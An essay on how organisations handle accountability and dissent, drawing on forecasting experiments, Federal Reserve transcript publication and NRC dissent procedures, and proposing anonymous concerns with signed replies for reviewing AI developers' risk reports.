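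Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability, which makes people search for information more thoroughly and less likely to keep investing in something that is failing. But Patil and colleagues point out that participants in these studies usually didn't know what their judges considered a good method, so they had to think of one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure without thinking, even if it is bad. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, also found that the advantage of process accountability in simple tasks did not carry over to more complex ones.

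*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the best test, a ten-month experiment that randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, or both equally. They all received the same forecasting training and worked alone or in teams on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

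Half of each process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, trained forecasters rated people's written reasons without seeing their names or probabilities. The process group therefore had to give reasons that others could judge, but remained anonymous to the raters.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens has also given a 25% chance to it not happening, so the score is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The scores below are for each group's average forecast.

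| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | How often reading their reasons led someone to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a 59% chance earns a score of 0.330, and giving it a 63% chance earns 0.277. The difference is modest (a standardised effect of 0.23), but it grew over the season. Outcome accountability seems to have left people freer to find out what worked.

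The process group wrote more persuasive reasons. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the reasons. Holding people to both standards reduced accuracy only a little and kept most of the persuasiveness. That looks like a sensible compromise for a company, which needs some people to be right and others to understand why.

Chang and colleagues also compared a separate group of forecasters who were accountable for outcomes with a group who were not accountable at all. The groups scored 0.282 and 0.411 respectively, a much larger gap. But the researchers did not randomly assign the unaccountable forecasters in the same way as the others, and gave them no feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence that accountability itself made the difference.

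An AI developer would have trouble copying the tournament, because a claim like "this model could help someone make a biological weapon" may never be proved right or wrong. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss a related problem in intelligence work, where a sound warning can look wrong because somebody acted on it. If a developer adds safeguards after an engineer's warning and nothing bad happens, a scorekeeper might count the warning as a false alarm.

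Smaller predictions can be checked. The engineer could predict that a longer run would raise the model's score by at least ten points, and the company could find out within days. Tetlock and Mellers argue that scoring such predictions can protect dissenters, since a record of being right can make up for the career damage of taking an unpopular position. Forecasters can game the scoring, for instance by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions.

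### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

Unlike the tournament's forecasters, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, have careers at stake. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that the tapes were erased once the minutes were ready. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, and later extended this to all future meetings, with a five-year delay. Members now knew that the public would eventually be able to read their remarks under their names.

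Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using transcripts from 1989 to 1997. They looked for disagreement voiced in discussion as well as in formal votes, since a member may object at length and then vote with the chair. Members became less willing to voice dissent after the change, about both interest rates and the likely direction of future policy, as an earlier version of the paper had also reported (Meade and Stasavage, 2004).

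Comparing the years before and after 1993 has a weakness, because the economy changed too, and members might have disagreed less simply because there was less to disagree about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newer members with experienced ones. Newer members still have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while changes in the economy should affect everyone.

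In an invented example, newer members' objections fall from 10 per meeting to 5, and experienced members' fall from 10 to 8. The method attributes the extra fall of three to career concerns. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it can't detect any effect that publication had on both equally.

Hansen and colleagues used software to sort what members said into topics. After the change, newer members used more figures and covered a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the less scripted debate about what to do, they interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. Publication therefore seems to have led to both better preparation and more conformity.

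To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential, particularly with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. That is plausible, but a member can influence what the committee talks about without improving its decisions. Members may also have had their real arguments in private before the meeting, and the transcripts would not include those.

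A developer could follow this division by putting names on prepared risk assessments, since authors who expect scrutiny will probably check their figures. It could leave names out of any record of the early discussion in which people try out half-formed doubts.

Publication can't fully explain the lack of open dissent at the Federal Reserve. In *The FOMC*, Meade puts official dissent at 7.5% of votes, but finds that members disagreed about interest rates roughly 30% of the time in internal discussion. Meade (2005) gives an average dissent rate of 17% from mid-1998 at the Bank of England, where the public also learns how each member voted. The Bank's committee has a flatter hierarchy and its members expect to answer individually for their votes, whereas the chair dominates at the Federal Reserve. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred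 change in interest rates carries over almost one for one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect.

### Dissent that somebody has to answer

A named objector gives up a good deal of protection, and should get something in return. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, the objector gets an independent review. An NRC employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". The procedure runs roughly as follows:

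1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, they submit a signed statement describing the agency's position, their own view and what might happen if the agency doesn't change course.
2. A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of people who had no part in the disputed decision, and the employee can suggest names for one of the seats.
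3. The panel meets the employee to settle exactly what they are objecting to, investigates, and sends a written report to the head of the responsible office.
4. The head of that office decides, and gives the employee the reasons in writing.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, normally to the agency's most senior career official.
6. Once the case is over, the agency publishes a summary. The employee can ask it to release the full file, which it does after removing sensitive material.

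The NRC also has a "non-concurrence" procedure for staff who object to a document before the agency issues it. This procedure would suit a draft risk assessment better than a panel that takes months, which would often finish after a model's release.

Michael Peck had been the senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment would withstand the shaking. The panel and the head of the office disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But the NRC released the file, so an outside seismologist could compare Peck's argument with the agency's answer and decide which was better. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises employees anything similar in its published policy.

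The NRC forbids retaliation, yet some employees who used its dissent procedures have complained of poorer appraisals, lost promotions or exclusion from work. Such complaints are hard to verify, but hearing about them can still discourage colleagues from dissenting.

The US State Department offers dissenters less. Since 1971, its Dissent Channel has let staff send signed objections about foreign policy to the department's leaders, and the policy planning staff must give a substantive reply. No independent panel examines the objection, and the department doesn't normally publish it. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. When a House committee later demanded the cable, the department resisted, arguing that publicity would make staff less candid. It eventually let members of the committee read the cable with the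 names removed, so the signatories were accountable to their own leaders but not to Congress.

### Signed reviews at Anthropic

The Alignment Stress-Testing Team's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk is the closest a frontier developer has come to publishing signed dissent. The team's job includes finding weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names the four people who wrote the main report and the two who wrote the internal review, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Ziegler and Hubinger accepted the report's overall conclusion but questioned some of the evidence and arguments behind it, as did METR in its own review.

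According to Anthropic (2025), both groups of reviewers, and the company's technical employees more broadly, could read the passages it withheld from the public, and it asked the reviewers whether withholding them was appropriate. The main team finished its primary draft on August 20 and the final version on October 26, so the reviewers had about two months to challenge it. Little depended on the outcome, however, because the models were already in use and Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report.

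METR's next review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came closer to recording both objections and replies. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the staff survey that METR also criticised. Anthropic sent METR the draft report on February 11, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Two weeks later, METR sent back a draft of its review, labelling each problem minor, significant or critical. Anthropic revised the report by March 3. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and listed them so that readers could see what had changed.

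A reader can therefore trace many objections from METR's first complaint to Anthropic's correction. METR dropped others after private correspondence, and readers often have to take its word that Anthropic's answer was good. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor issue. METR finished weeks after the public began using the model.

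Under its current policy, Anthropic will choose outside reviewers who have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and reasons to be candid. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. But it sends them the report up to a week after the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get it, when the chief executive and the RSO have normally already approved it. Reviewers can therefore embarrass the company over a bad decision, but they will usually be too late to prevent it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

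The policy also requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic notes that the employees who see the unredacted text, at least 200 of them, can speak up if they think this has happened. But only the RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the trust can make the finding that triggers the review. An employee who thinks the public version is misleading has to persuade one of them, and the policy doesn't require any of them to reply.

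### Who can afford to sign

Ziegler and Hubinger took less of a risk by signing their review than an ordinary engineer would, because they had been assigned to criticise the report. Unlike a devil's advocate, they were giving their own opinions. An engineer on the evaluation team who wrote the same review would be criticising their manager's work without being asked.

The main weakness of signed dissent is that its users will tend to be senior people, people whose job is to criticise, and people who could easily find another job. The evidence from the Federal Reserve is consistent with this, since the newer members were the ones who toned down their dissent when they knew the public would read it. Similarly, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names.

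Even people with secure jobs may lose influence if they dissent. Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years and the chair can't dismiss them, yet Metals Mine's *Why Fed Officials Rarely Vote Against the Chair* cites research finding that members who vote against the consensus have less influence on later decisions. Their colleagues may stop listening to them, or members with unusual views may tend both to dissent and to fail to persuade the majority. Either way, a member who expects to lose influence may save their dissent for a more important decision.

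Job insecurity can also distort decision-makers' judgement. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board. An executive who fears for their position might defend a bad risk rating for the same reason.

The loss is worst when only junior people know about a problem. Suppose three junior evaluators know that the biology test was too short, and each has a 10% chance of signing an objection. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If each instead has a 50% chance of sending an unsigned note, the chance that the company hears about the problem is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who share a manager probably wouldn't decide independently. But a company that relies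 on signed objections could easily miss the flaws that only the people running the tests can see.

Besides making an inquiry easier, signing lets an objector openly reject a poor reply. If the objector turns out to be right, colleagues also know whom to listen to next time.

### An unsigned concern with a signed answer

A company can let people raise concerns anonymously and still require a named person to answer them. Anthropic could do this in the comment round on a draft Risk Report. Every employee who reads the draft could submit concerns through a system that hides their names and lets the company write back. Staff would combine duplicates and assign each concern to someone competent who had not worked on the disputed section. That person would reply under their own name before the chief executive and the RSO made their decision. The respondent would have to accept the concern and describe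 the change, reject it and give the reason, or name a check that would settle it and a deadline for carrying it out.

The research on accountability suggests that the evaluators who chose the time limit should supply the logs but leave the reply to somebody else. They have already committed themselves to the limit, so they would probably look for ways to defend it. The person who replies should know from the start that they will have to sign the answer, and shouldn't know what the chief executive hopes it will say. They also wouldn't know whether the note came from a new employee or the head of research, so they couldn't adjust the answer to the author's rank.

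The engineer could respond once through the same system, perhaps to say that the reply had misunderstood the test. If they still disagreed, they could sign the objection and ask for a panel like the NRC's, with one member chosen from names they suggested. By then they would have seen the company's best answer and could judge whether the matter was worth the risk of signing. An engineer who didn't dare sign could ask a member of the Stress-Testing Team to adopt the objection. The original note, the reply and any remaining disagreement would go to the Board and the trust before approval.

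The work seems manageable. If 200 readers submitted 40 concerns and merging reduced these to 25, spending two hours on each would take 50 hours. A few people might submit many trivial complaints, and staff could give those one-line answers. People who sign their answers may also become cautious and let lawyers remove anything candid. The Board could check for this by reading a few replies alongside the concerns that prompted them.

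The arrangement works best for concerns that someone else can check from the logs, like the one about the biology test. It would be less help to the engineer who knows about the restarted run, because so few other people know about it. That engineer might do better to report confidentially to an outside reviewer, who could ask for the logs of every restarted run.
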